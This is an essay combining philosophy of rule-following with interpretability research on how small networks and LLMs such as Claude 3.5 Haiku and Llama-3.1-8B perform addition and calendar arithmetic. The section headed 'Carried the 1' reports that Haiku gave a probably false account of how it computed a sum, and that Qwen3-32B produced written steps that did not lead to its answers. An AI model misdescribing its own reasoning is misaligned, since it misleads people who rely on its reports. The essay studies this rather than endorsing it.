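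Four more training runs with different random starting weights produced the same method with other frequencies, three or four in each network. It's less clear why training finds Fourier features. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training won't necessarily discover them just because they work, and tries to derive them from statistics of the training sums. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also offers a theory of how they emerge. Large language models have Fourier features for numbers too.

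### The clock and the pizza

Networks can reach the same answers in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. They called the method described above the Clock, and argued that some of their networks used a different method, the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle.

On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4. So do 10 and 6, and their midpoint lies towards 8, directly opposite 2. All the pairs with this sum have midpoints on the line from 2 to 8, and each of the other sums has a line of its own. The network has to work out which line a midpoint is on, and it can ignore which side of the centre the point is on by taking absolute values. The score for an answer c comes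 out at roughly

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart a and b are, and it is zero when they are directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so a Pizza network with only one circle can't distinguish the two sums, but one with several circles can. One of the Pizza networks got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, 91.4% with three, and all with six.

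The method a network learned depended mainly on attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much information it takes from each position in the text. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, and those with attention fixed at a constant tended to learn the Pizza. Many learned neither. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

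Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the Clock and the Pizza are two different methods. They downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as examples and examined the inputs to each group of neurons. They found a disc of midpoints in both the Clock network and the Pizza network. Each neuron receives the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, whereas the Clock requires a product. After examining hundreds of newly trained networks, they concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. If they are right, Nanda and colleagues were mistaken about how their network combines the two numbers, but their findings about the circles, the frequencies and the form of the final scores still hold. Some of the disagreement is about what to measure, since Zhong and colleagues had sorted networks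 largely by patterns in their outputs.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), proposed a single description for all these networks and compared them to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the candidates, and together they leave only one. Similarly, each frequency favours a band of possible answers, and the true answer is where the bands overlap.

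### Which sign stands for one?

Kripke's sceptic has fewer grounds for doubt here than he had with Anna. There are only 12,769 sums, and researchers can check every one, so there is no larger sum at which the network might turn out to have been computing quus. He can still ask what makes an answer right, but the sign the network gives for each pair of signs is definite.

It doesn't follow that the signs stand for anything definite. We can see this with five numbers instead of 113. Suppose that each sign stands for twice the usual number, modulo 5:

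| Sign | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Doubled reading | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The line "2 + 4 = 1" is true on the usual reading, because 6 leaves 1 on division by 5. On the doubled reading it means that 4 + 3 = 2, which is also true, because 7 leaves 2. Every line of the addition table stays true when its numbers are multiplied by any k, since k(a + b) = ka + kb. When the modulus is prime and k isn't 0, multiplying by k never gives two numbers the same remainder, so each sign still stands for a different number.

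Modulo 113, k can be anything from 1 to 112, so there are 112 readings, including the usual one, on which every line of the table is true. These are the only such readings that keep the operation as addition. If f(n) is the number that the sign "n" stands for, then f(2) must be f(1) + f(1), f(3) must be f(2) + f(1), and so on, so f(n) = n · f(1). The reading therefore depends only on what "1" stands for, which can be any number except 0. The table fixes the reference of only one sign, "0", because adding 0 leaves every number unchanged.

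Looking inside the network does not settle what the signs stand for. At frequency 14, the sign "a" corresponds to a turn of 14a/113, which is the same as 7 × 2a/113. If the signs stand for doubled numbers, the same weights therefore have a frequency of 7 instead of 14. The full set becomes 7, 21, 26, 36 and 39, which is equally good (frequencies k and 113 − k count as the same, since they differ only in the direction of turning). The circles also don't show which number comes after 0. On the circle for k = 14, the neighbours of "0" are "8" and "105", and on the circle for k = 35 they are "42" and "71". McCracken and colleagues use this freedom to renumber the inputs by multiplication so that a neuron's frequency becomes 1, which makes neurons with different frequencies easy to compare.

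Even the operation is open to reinterpretation. Power and colleagues noted that, for a prime p, addition modulo p − 1 and multiplication of non-zero numbers modulo p are indistinguishable to a network, because the two tables are the same apart from the names of the symbols. Addition modulo 113 can be reinterpreted in a similar way. If the sign "n" stands for the remainder when 4ⁿ is divided by 227, the network is multiplying modulo 227, because 4ᵃ × 4ᵇ = 4ᵃ⁺ᵇ. The exponents start again at 113 because 4¹¹³ leaves a remainder of 1.

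If one laboratory prepares a table of sums modulo 113 and another prepares a table of these products modulo 227, and they match up their signs in this way, they will produce identical files. If they also start from the same random weights, they will train identical networks. Two tables are therefore enough to create the situation for which Hattiangadi and Schoubye had to imagine a whole community whose writings look like English but mean something else. If "1" means one in the first network and four in the second, the difference lies in the laboratories, which give the networks' signs their meanings.

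### One hour later

Applying the network to a practical task would remove this freedom in interpreting its signs. Suppose that days were 113 hours long and somebody used the network to work out times. She enters the sign for the present hour together with "1" and treats the answer as the time one hour later. This ties "1" to an advance of one hour and, since f(n) = n · f(1), settles all the other signs as well. It rules out the doubled reading, which would make her an hour early for everything she planned this way.

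Adding more signs to the game narrows down the readings only if some of them already have a meaning, either because somebody applies them or because they inherit it from people who do. Suppose we add "next", with rules that lead from "0" to "1", from "1" to "2" and so on round to "0" again. If "next" means "one more", the doubled reading makes these new rules false. But we can also read "next" as "two more", and then all the rules are true again.

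### Roles without objects

The natural numbers don't allow this kind of renumbering. The same reasoning shows that f(n) = n · f(1), but sums of natural numbers don't wrap around, so the signs stand only for multiples of f(1). For the signs to cover all the natural numbers, one of those multiples must be 1, so f(1) = 1. (With negative numbers, the only alternative swaps every number with its negative.) The pupil whose "5" meant ten doesn't contradict this, because her numerals would name only the even numbers.

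The rules of addition therefore give every natural number a role that no other number has. Zero is the number that changes nothing when added. One is the only nonzero number that isn't the sum of two nonzero numbers, two is one plus one, and so on. It matters how the rules are stated, because the usual axioms also have non-standard models, which contain extra numbers.

But identifying a number's role doesn't identify an object. In 1965 Benacerraf imagined two children who learn that numbers are sets (collections). Both take 0 to be the empty set, ∅. For one child, each later number is the set whose only member is the previous number, so 2 is {{∅}}. For the other, each number is the set of all smaller numbers, so 2 is {∅, {∅}}. They agree about every sum and count eggs equally well, but they disagree about whether 1 is a member of 3, and nothing in arithmetic settles who is right. Benacerraf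 concluded that numbers aren't sets, or objects at all, since any sequence of things with the right structure would do.

Applied use doesn't help here as it did with the hours. It can show that "2" has the role of two rather than four, but not which set "2" names, because a shopkeeper's stock count comes out the same whichever sets her numerals name.

### Is a place in the pattern enough?

Benacerraf's conclusion suits conceptual role theories well. If a numeral gets its content from its place in a pattern of inferences, there is no further question about which object it names. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend a theory of this kind against Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment. They point out that a postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only online. In their view, we understand "postage stamp"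 because of how it connects with payment, letters and delivery, not because we have the possible stamps in mind. They think that what a model means depends on how its internal states relate to each other, and that nobody can infer this from its training data or objective.

The theory is attractive for arithmetic because it doesn't need a causal chain leading back to the number eight. Nanda and colleagues' work also comes close to the kind of examination Piantadosi and Hill ask for. The internal states for 50, 80 and 17 are related in the same way as the numbers.

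112 of the network's signs can change places without changing the pattern of addition. In that pattern, "1" differs from "2" only in that adding "1" to itself gives "2", and "2" is related to "4" in the same way. From the signs' roles alone, we can work out how they are related, but not which of them means one.

The same thing happens with one of Piantadosi and Hill's own examples. They say that a symbol AND means "and" only if it interacts with TRUE and FALSE in the right way, giving TRUE when both inputs are TRUE and FALSE otherwise. If we read TRUE as false and FALSE as true, AND gives false when both inputs are false and true otherwise, which is how "or" behaves. Adding a symbol for "not" doesn't help, since "not" behaves the same way after the swap. The right interactions may be necessary for AND to mean "and", as Piantadosi and Hill say, but they aren't sufficient. Presumably AND means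 "and" rather than "or" because people assert what is true and act on it, which the truth table leaves out.

A role can also be described in more or less detail. If every relation between internal states counts, then a network that arranges its numbers in a circle and one that arranges them along a line mean different things by "1", even though they give the same answer to every sum. This seems wrong, as it would be wrong to say that two people mean different things by "plus" because one of them adds from left to right. If only the broad pattern counts, the two networks mean the same thing by "1", but the pattern is also the same under all 112 readings. Counting every relation wouldn't pick out one reading either, because the frequencies can change along with the numbers.

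Piantadosi and Hill reasonably reply that reference can be part of a word's role but doesn't have to be. They also cite experiments in which a model trained on text recovered much of the structure of the space of colours, and in which a few examples linking words to the world were enough to line up a model's structure with the real one. The network would lead one to expect this, since tying a single sign to an hour settles almost all of what its signs stand for. But for this network, that tie can't be optional if "1" is to mean one.

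Ordinary arithmetic suits conceptual-role theories better than addition of remainders does, because each natural number has a role of its own. But that role depends on an infinite pattern, and no model or person has ever produced more than a finite part of it. If conceptual role has to come from what a system actually does, Llama-3.2-1B's numerals don't have quite the role of the natural numbers, because the model gets nearly all sixteen-digit additions wrong.

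## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Anyone who thinks a numeral gets its content from what a system does with it needs to know how the system gets from the question to the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes part of this process for one sum, 36 + 59, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and reports most of the experiments on the sum.

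A neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. So the researchers trained a stand-in for part of Haiku, with 30 million simpler units called features. Only a few features are active on any piece of text, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. To see what each feature does when Haiku adds, the researchers ran Haiku on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activity at the "=" sign. They then traced which features contributed to which others in producing the answer "95".

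The stand-in doesn't reproduce Haiku exactly. Lindsey and colleagues say their method works well on only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that even there it misses most of what the model does. So they treat a traced path as a hypothesis and test it by changing the activity of Haiku itself.

### A rough size and an exact last digit

Haiku computes the approximate size of the sum and its last digit on separate, parallel paths. On the path for size, a feature that responds to adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for totals near 92. On the path for the last digit, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates features for totals ending in 5. A path of intermediate precision also contributes. Together, the paths give "95" the highest probability. The researchers call the features in the middle of these paths lookup-table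 features, because the model seems to have memorised that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, as children memorise their addition tables.

The estimate of 92 is wrong but close enough, because 95 is the nearest number that ends in 5. This works for any sum if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true total, since numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. The model doesn't need to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, because the estimate is based on both whole numbers. But an estimate of 89 would make 85 the nearest match, which is also the answer a child gets by forgetting to carry.

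There is a mathematical reason why the model needs something like the lookup-table features. A feature adds up a contribution from each of the two numbers and is active only if the total is above zero. If h(a, b) is that total, then

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same contributions. Suppose that a feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. The left side is then positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive, and the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4. A feature that gets its input directly from the two numbers therefore can't respond to exactly the sums that make 5. The model needs an intermediate step, such as a feature for one pair of last digits.

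To check the account, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to the negative of their normal activity. When they did this to the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path shut down, but the feature for totals near 92 stayed mostly intact, and the model output 98 with high confidence. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of either number shut down the size path but did not affect the last-digit path. When they suppressed the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9, the model's probabilities spread over a range of about five numbers, as expected if only the estimate remained.

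The experiments are good evidence that the two paths are separate, but they don't explain what the last-digit path does when part of it is missing. If the model added the remaining digit to itself, that would explain why it answered 98 with the 6 suppressed, since 9 and 9 make 18, but not why it answered 91 with the 9 suppressed, since 6 and 6 make 12. Ameisen and colleagues warn against this sort of numerology.

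### Minutes, costs and volume numbers

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't contain a written sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a table of astronomical observations, where recent observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. One observation began at 6 minutes past the hour, and the feature was active where the model had to predict its ending minute, 45.

In a table of business costs, the feature was active before the figure $35,820, which follows $26,880 in a column that rises by about $8,970 a row. The 9 presumably comes from rounding 8,970 to nine thousand. The column isn't quite regular, since 26,880 + 8,970 is 35,850, so the correct sum and the correct prediction of the text differ here, but only from the fourth digit.

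The feature was active in academic citations too. The journal *Polymer* published volume 36 in 1995. If a journal publishes one volume a year, the year of any volume is its number plus the year before the journal began, here 36 + 1959. When Haiku predicts the year in this citation, five features that also appear in plain sums combine with features for journals that began around 1960 and for journals that began in a year ending in 0.

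Lindsey and colleagues report an intervention for only one of these three cases, the citation. Suppressing the feature for 6 and 9 changed the predicted year, mostly through its effect on later features. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, as expected. For the observation times and the costs, they show that the feature is active and that its activity makes sense, but not that the prediction depends on it. They also don't explain how the model determines when to add and which numbers to add.

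The citation is relevant to the view that sums get their content partly from application. The clerk could add numerals and count eggs, but the two skills were unconnected. In Haiku, the same feature contributes to a bare sum and to working out a date from a volume number, and the swap shows that the date depends on it. One citation is a small sample, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports a shared mechanism for months, days and hours in Llama-3.1-8B.

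Haiku also reuses its addition features within longer calculations. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards printing "9", but when the text shows that a multiplication remains, they also activate features that lead to "27". The addition features therefore do more than make the model print a particular numeral.

### Heuristics, helices and carries

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that open-weight models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each make some answers more likely. When Llama3-8B completes "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Together, these neurons produce the answer 158, with each adding a little to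 its probability.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types like these. When they silenced all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that type applied to fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. Problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than problems it got right, but those neurons supported the correct answer slightly less. In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics developed gradually during training, and the researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced a different method.

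Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more orderly method. They found that models represent a number as a helix, which combines its positions on a line and on four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They propose that models add by turning the circles, as in the Clock method. On the circle of period 10, 36 and 59 correspond to 0.6 and 0.9 of a turn, ignoring whole turns. Together they make 1.5 turns, which ends at the position for 5, the last digit of the sum. On the circle of period 100, they make 0.95 of a turn, which gives the size of the sum.

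Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the helix matters by replacing GPT-J's activity for one of the numbers with its best-fitting helix. This restored the right answer nearly as well as the real activity did, whereas a helix fitted to the numbers in a random order didn't work. But they couldn't isolate the step that turns the helices for 36 and 59 into the helix for 95. This matters because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that even small networks don't multiply waves as the Clock requires. The helix for the total also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one of several methods a model uses together.

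Much of the evidence on how language models add fits both the algorithm view and the heuristics view, though *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which gives a layer-by-layer account of addition in LLaMA-3-8B, presents the two as opposed. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that is active whenever the total ends in 5 a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it responds to a position on the circle of period 10. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so they were partly describing the same neurons. Ameisen and colleagues think Haiku's features broadly agree with both accounts, although some, such as one for totals that start with 9, don't fit a description in terms of circles.

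Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) make another proposal, which fits Haiku less well. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, they read off the answer GPT-NeoX-20B would have given after each layer, for sums with totals up to 520. The correct total appeared only in the last layers. In earlier layers, often only one of the two numbers appeared as the most likely output, and they suggest that the model treats this number as the input to a function that gradually transforms the other. But a number can influence the result without ever being the most likely output, and Haiku's lookup-table features respond to both numbers together.

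These studies used totals short enough for the models to write as a single token. A model that writes a long total from left to right has to work out each carry before it writes the digits to the right. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined this in Qwen3-4B, which reads and writes one digit at a time. They propose that the model estimates how much all the columns to the right contribute to the current column, without first rounding down to a whole carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens and units together make 151, so they contribute 1.51 to the hundreds column, and the carry is 1. A small error in the estimate changes the carry only if the contribution is close to a whole number.

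The model's mistakes fit this proposal, since off-by-one digits were common when the contribution was near a whole number and rare when it was near a half. In one example, the model wrote a 9 instead of an 8. It apparently carried 1, although the columns to the right contributed only 0.899 and there was nothing to carry. Wen and colleagues also computed each digit from probes for the column total and the carry, and got 86.7% of digits right. Using the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while using the true column total raised it only to 90.5%, so the carry seems to be the weaker part.

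Wen and colleagues could also change the digit the model wrote by shifting its final-layer activity from states with a carry of 1 towards states with a carry of 2. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the same shift also goes from states in which the model writes 4 to states in which it writes 5. The shift might have changed the digit even if it had nothing to do with carrying.

The four main studies cover different sums and measure different things, so the figures in the last column aren't comparable.

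| Study | Models | Problems | How much the account explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 36 + 59 in detail | No overall figure for addition |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Four operations, with numbers up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B | In Llama3-8B, the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance on problems it gets right |
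| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J (80.5% correct), Pythia-6.9B (77.2%), Llama3.1-8B (98.0%) | Sums of two numbers up to 99 | In GPT-J, the helix has about 86% of the effect of the real activity |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Sums of three ten-digit numbers | The noisy-carry model explains about 80% of the variation in rates of off-by-one errors |

### Do shortcuts amount to addition?

Someone can follow the rule for addition without using the school method. That method is for numerals in columns, and people can also add with an abacus or heaps of marbles. Ameisen and colleagues invite readers to try 36 + 59 in their heads. Some people will add 60 and take away 1, and others may notice that the answer is in the nineties and ends in 5. We wouldn't say that any of them had failed to add. The school method relies on memory too, since its first step is to recall that 6 and 9 make 15.

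A more plausible requirement is that the system must have an algorithm for addition, which people usually take to mean a method that would work for numbers of any length. A fixed procedure that gives the right answers for the numbers the system can handle isn't enough, because looking up 10,000 memorised sums would then count. Haiku's two paths don't provide a general method by themselves. The estimate has to be right to within about 5% for 36 + 59, but to within roughly one part in a billion for ten-digit numbers. Qwen3-4B avoids this problem by working digit by digit, though it still makes mistakes. Transformers can learn accurate methods for longer sums. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained one on six-digit addition and recovered its algorithm.

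The comparison with mental arithmetic partly counts against the models. An adult who answers "in the nineties, ending in 5" can usually fall back on a general method for longer numbers, and can use it to check a quick answer. She can also explain why her shortcuts work, for example that adding 60 instead of 59 gives a result that is 1 too high. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe help because they tend to make the right answers more likely, and nothing in the study suggests that the model has a separate method for checking its answers.

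The heuristics aren't a list of memorised answers, though. The last digit of a total depends only on the last digits of the numbers, and Haiku's features use this fact. A table for 100 pairs of last digits, together with an estimate, can replace a table for 10,000 pairs of numbers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* reserves the term "principled understanding" for a model that replaces memorised facts with a compact circuit connecting them. Haiku partly does this, even though it still relies on a memorised table. The same paper holds that language models differ from people in running such different mechanisms side by side, but that difference alone doesn't show that a model isn't adding.

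An account of rule-following that places no demands on a system's method makes following the rule too easy. On such an account, a system follows the rule if its answers can be corrected by the standard of addition, which might come from other people's assessments or from the functions that the model's states acquired in training. This would explain why 85 is a mistake. But we could hold a machine that prints random numbers to the same standard, and it would get almost every sum wrong without following any rule.

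Haiku has a closer connection with the rule than that. Training presumably strengthened the feature for 6 and 9 because 5 was repeatedly the correct final digit in texts by people who could add. If those people had followed a different rule, the model would have developed different features. Haiku therefore prints "95" indirectly because of the rule for addition, which is a good reason to say that it adds two-digit numbers and doesn't merely give the same answers as people who do. There is much less reason to say that it follows the rule for numbers of every length, since the study didn't test long sums.

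### "Carried the 1"

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. When they traced the answer again in this longer conversation, they found the same features as when the sum was given alone. Their method could have missed a carry, but Haiku's account is probably false. They think Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums in a different way.

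Whether this counts against Haiku depends on whether we take its reply as an account of how it calculated or as a justification of the answer. Suppose a woman sees at once that 36 and 59 make 95, then goes through the columns when a child asks how she did it. Her explanation doesn't describe how she got the answer, but it shows that 95 is right, and we would take it as a sign that she can add. Haiku's reply justifies 95 equally well. It contains a correct column addition, so the model did go through the school method in writing after it had answered. But because 95 was already in the conversation, we can't tell whether the written steps would have led there on their own.

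A stated rule is better evidence of rule-following when it affects what the speaker does. If the woman had first said 85, gone through the columns and then corrected herself, the school method would have governed her answer without having produced it. Researchers could test this in a model by putting a wrong total into the conversation, asking for the working, and seeing whether the model withdraws the total. Lindsey and colleagues don't report such a test for addition. Barman and colleagues' results for a different model, Qwen3-32B, are discouraging, because the model often gave the right total after writing down steps that didn't lead to it.

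Haiku's explanation is therefore slight evidence that it can state what the rule requires, but no evidence that the stated rule guided its answer. This is a reason not to rely on the model's own account of how it calculates. But it isn't evidence that Haiku failed to add, because a person can also add correctly and be wrong about how she did it.

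## Six months after August: one mechanism for bare and applied sums

You can find the month six months after August by counting on your fingers. You can also use the fact that August is the eighth month, add 6 to get 14, and subtract 12 to get 2, which is February. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues argue that Llama-3.1-8B uses the second method, and that it adds 6 and 8 with the same neurons it uses for "6 + 8 =". If they are right, the link between sums and dates that Lindsey and colleagues found in a single citation is much more systematic in this model.

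The researchers asked the model which month comes one to twenty-four months after each month of the year, and asked similar questions about weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. They also gave it bare sums of numbers from 1 to 100, and it got 97% of them right. For steps of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions. For longer steps, it got only about half right.

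### A circle the model doesn't turn

Language models arrange the months in a circle in their activations. Llama got every months question right when the answer fell in the same calendar year, and it did worse the more often it had to go back to January. This would be surprising if Llama added by turning circles, as the small network that learned addition modulo 113 did. That method would find six months after August by turning August's position halfway round. A turn works the same way wherever it starts, so "four months after November" should be no harder than "four months after January".

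| Questions about | No return to the start | One return | Two returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100.0% | 68.1% | 30.8% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 87.8% | 25.0% |
| Hours | 100.0% | 81.1% | 17.8% |

Probe results are also evidence against the turning circle. Probes detected the circle of months at the word "August" throughout the model's layers. At the end of the question, where the model computes its answer, they detected no reliable circle until layers 22 to 25, although the answer had begun to appear by layer 18. Llama also did worse on explicit questions such as "What is (8 + 6) mod 12?" than on calendar questions in the same range.

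### Swapping April for October

At each layer, the model's activity at the end of the question is a list of 4,096 numbers. Information about the starting month needn't sit in particular entries of the list, but it may lie along a few directions in the space of such lists. Feucht and colleagues had an algorithm search for these directions. If they form the columns of a matrix R, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the intervention is

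h′ = h + R(Rᵀg − Rᵀh)

where h is the activity on the original question and g the activity on a different one. Rᵀ reads off how far each list extends along the chosen directions. The formula replaces these amounts in h with the amounts in g and leaves everything else alone.

Suppose the original question is about two months after April and the other is about six months after October. If R captures the starting month and nothing else, the patched model should answer December, two months after October. The algorithm adjusted R on 3,584 pairs of questions until swaps had the intended effect, and the researchers then tested it on 512 other pairs. With only eight directions, swapping the starting month worked on 93% of these, and swapping the number of months worked on 97.5%. The figures for weekdays and hours were between 94% and 99%. A similar method had mostly failed when Dalton tried it on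 carries in Olmo.

These swaps worked just before the block of neurons in layer 18. Just after it, swapping the starting month succeeded far less often, but swapping the whole answer now worked. So the model seems to combine the month and the number in that block. Bare sums changed in the same way at the same block, although the two numbers were harder to separate before it, with swaps succeeding only 62% and 64% of the time.

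This kind of search can mislead, because it may find directions that have the desired effect but that the model doesn't normally use. The search also used only questions that the model answers correctly. The next experiments are harder to dismiss, because nobody trained the directions to transfer a result from one kind of question to another.

### From 14 to February and back

If Llama turns "six months after August" into 6 + 8, its states after layer 18 on that prompt and on "6 + 8 =" should be interchangeable. Feucht and colleagues tested this by swapping activity from each task into the other, only along the directions they had found for the two tasks' answers.

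They first copied activity from bare sums into calendar questions. Activity from "6 + 8 =" should make the model answer "February" to any months question, because 14 is two more than 12. With the copied activity, the model gave the predicted month about as often as it normally gets months questions right, and it didn't print "14". Copying activity into questions about weekdays and hours produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

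They then copied activity from months questions into unrelated bare sums. Given the activity from "six months after August", the model tended to print "14". The patched model also distinguished between questions with the same answer, such as one month after August (8 + 1 = 9) and nine months after December (12 + 9 = 21), which are both September. The intervention never made a month more likely. So at this stage the model's state represents the sum, and the model converts it to a month afterwards.

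The copied activity also had an "echo", raising the probability of 114 as well as 14 and sometimes making 114 more likely than 14. If these echoes count as successes, the model printed the predicted number for just over 60% of the months questions. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama never needs to represent the hundreds to answer questions about months, because the sums are so small. This leaves some doubt about whether the state stands for fourteen or for any number ending in 14. The months questions in the study can't settle this, because none of them depends on the difference.

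The weekday results were odder. With Monday as 1, "three days after Friday" should give 3 + 5 = 8, but activity from weekday questions produced numbers that were four too high, as if Monday were 5. This numbering still gives the right day. Friday is 9, the sum is 12, and subtracting seven leaves 5, which is Monday. Weekdays have no standard numbering like the one people use for months when writing dates. But in a different experiment the results were cleanest with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2, and Feucht and colleagues don't claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

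### Probes from bare sums, and 28 neurons

In that other experiment, Feucht and colleagues trained probes on bare sums alone to detect Fourier features, which record where a number falls on circles of various periods. The probes worked best for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit counting in tens, rather than 7, 12 or 24. They then used the probes to steer the model on calendar questions. "Four months after March" gives the sum 7, so changing the features to represent 6 should make the model answer "June" instead of "July".

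To steer towards a total n, they set the sine and cosine readings for each period T to

10r · sin(2πn/T) and 10r · cos(2πn/T)

where r is the radius of the model's own reading. On average this moved the answers to the intended months, days and hours. But the researchers needed the factor of ten, so they were pushing the readings well beyond their original size. Even then it largely failed for "three months after January", while it worked for most targets with "seven months after January". They conclude that these features may not be enough by themselves to override what later layers do. Patching is therefore better evidence for the shared sum than steering is, though steering does show that directions learned from bare sums affect answers about the calendar.

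They also found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, that contribute strongly to the answers to bare sums. The next table shows how often the model was right when they silenced these neurons and when they silenced all the others in the layer. The calendar questions in the table have steps of up to one cycle.

| Task | Unmodified | The 28 silenced | All others in the layer silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
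| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |
| Bare sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |

By the same standard, 16 of the 28 matter for months and 15 for weekdays. The rest mostly respond to longer periods, which small sums don't need.

Each neuron takes two readings of the incoming activity and multiplies them. For the clock questions, one neuron's first reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Several such neurons together indicate the remainder of the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines two numbers into a total, and these neurons are a good candidate for it in this model. Feucht and colleagues don't assume that other models have the same mechanism, and they didn't study how Llama converts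 14 into February.

### Twenty months after October

The right answer to "What month is twenty months after October?" is June. October is the tenth month, 10 + 20 is 30, and subtracting 24 months leaves 6. Llama gets this wrong, but when Feucht and colleagues copied its activity on the question into a bare sum, it output 30. Across all the months questions that Llama answered wrongly, 63% of interventions produced the right sum.

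That is about the same rate as for months questions in general. So when the right sum failed to appear, the patching may often have been at fault rather than the model's addition, and many of the wrong months probably come from the conversion after the sum. (The general rate counts echoes such as 130 as successes, and the 63% may do so as well.)

The October question is a useful test of what it takes for a state to represent a sum. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding 2023) turns three familiar criteria for representation (information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation) into tests for language models. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition, because theories of representation disagree about the details.

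Information is the easiest criterion to meet. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures it as

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is how uncertain X is to begin with and H(X|Y) is how uncertain it remains once we know Y. If even and odd sums are equally common, a state that reveals only whether the sum is even carries one bit of information about it. Llama has two neurons that do roughly this job. When Feucht and colleagues silenced them, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers, such as the months just before and after the right one.

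Information alone doesn't explain how a state could be wrong. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) reports the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing were only carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. Weaker notions of information, like the formula above, allow errors, but the formula doesn't identify which cases are errors.

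Harding tests whether a model uses information by removing it from the model's activity and checking whether the model does worse. Silencing the 28 neurons is a rough version of this test. In the patching experiments, changing the sum to 14 makes the model produce the month that fits 14, which also shows that the later layers use the sum as a sum.

For the third criterion, Harding says a state is incorrect if it leads the rest of the system, working in its usual way, to treat the input as having a property it lacks. In Harding's example, a model rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher would test this by correcting the suspected state and checking whether the model then accepts the sentence.

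By this standard, the sum isn't misrepresented in the October question. The state for 30 is correct, but the model uses it incorrectly. Yetman uses a similar point to argue that misrepresentation shouldn't be a condition at all. Someone who always reads a map of Toronto with north and south reversed will reliably get lost, even if the map is perfect, so a correct representation can produce failure as well as success. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also calls Harding's third criterion redundant for its purposes, which concern beliefs, but it adds requirements that beliefs be coherent and uniform.

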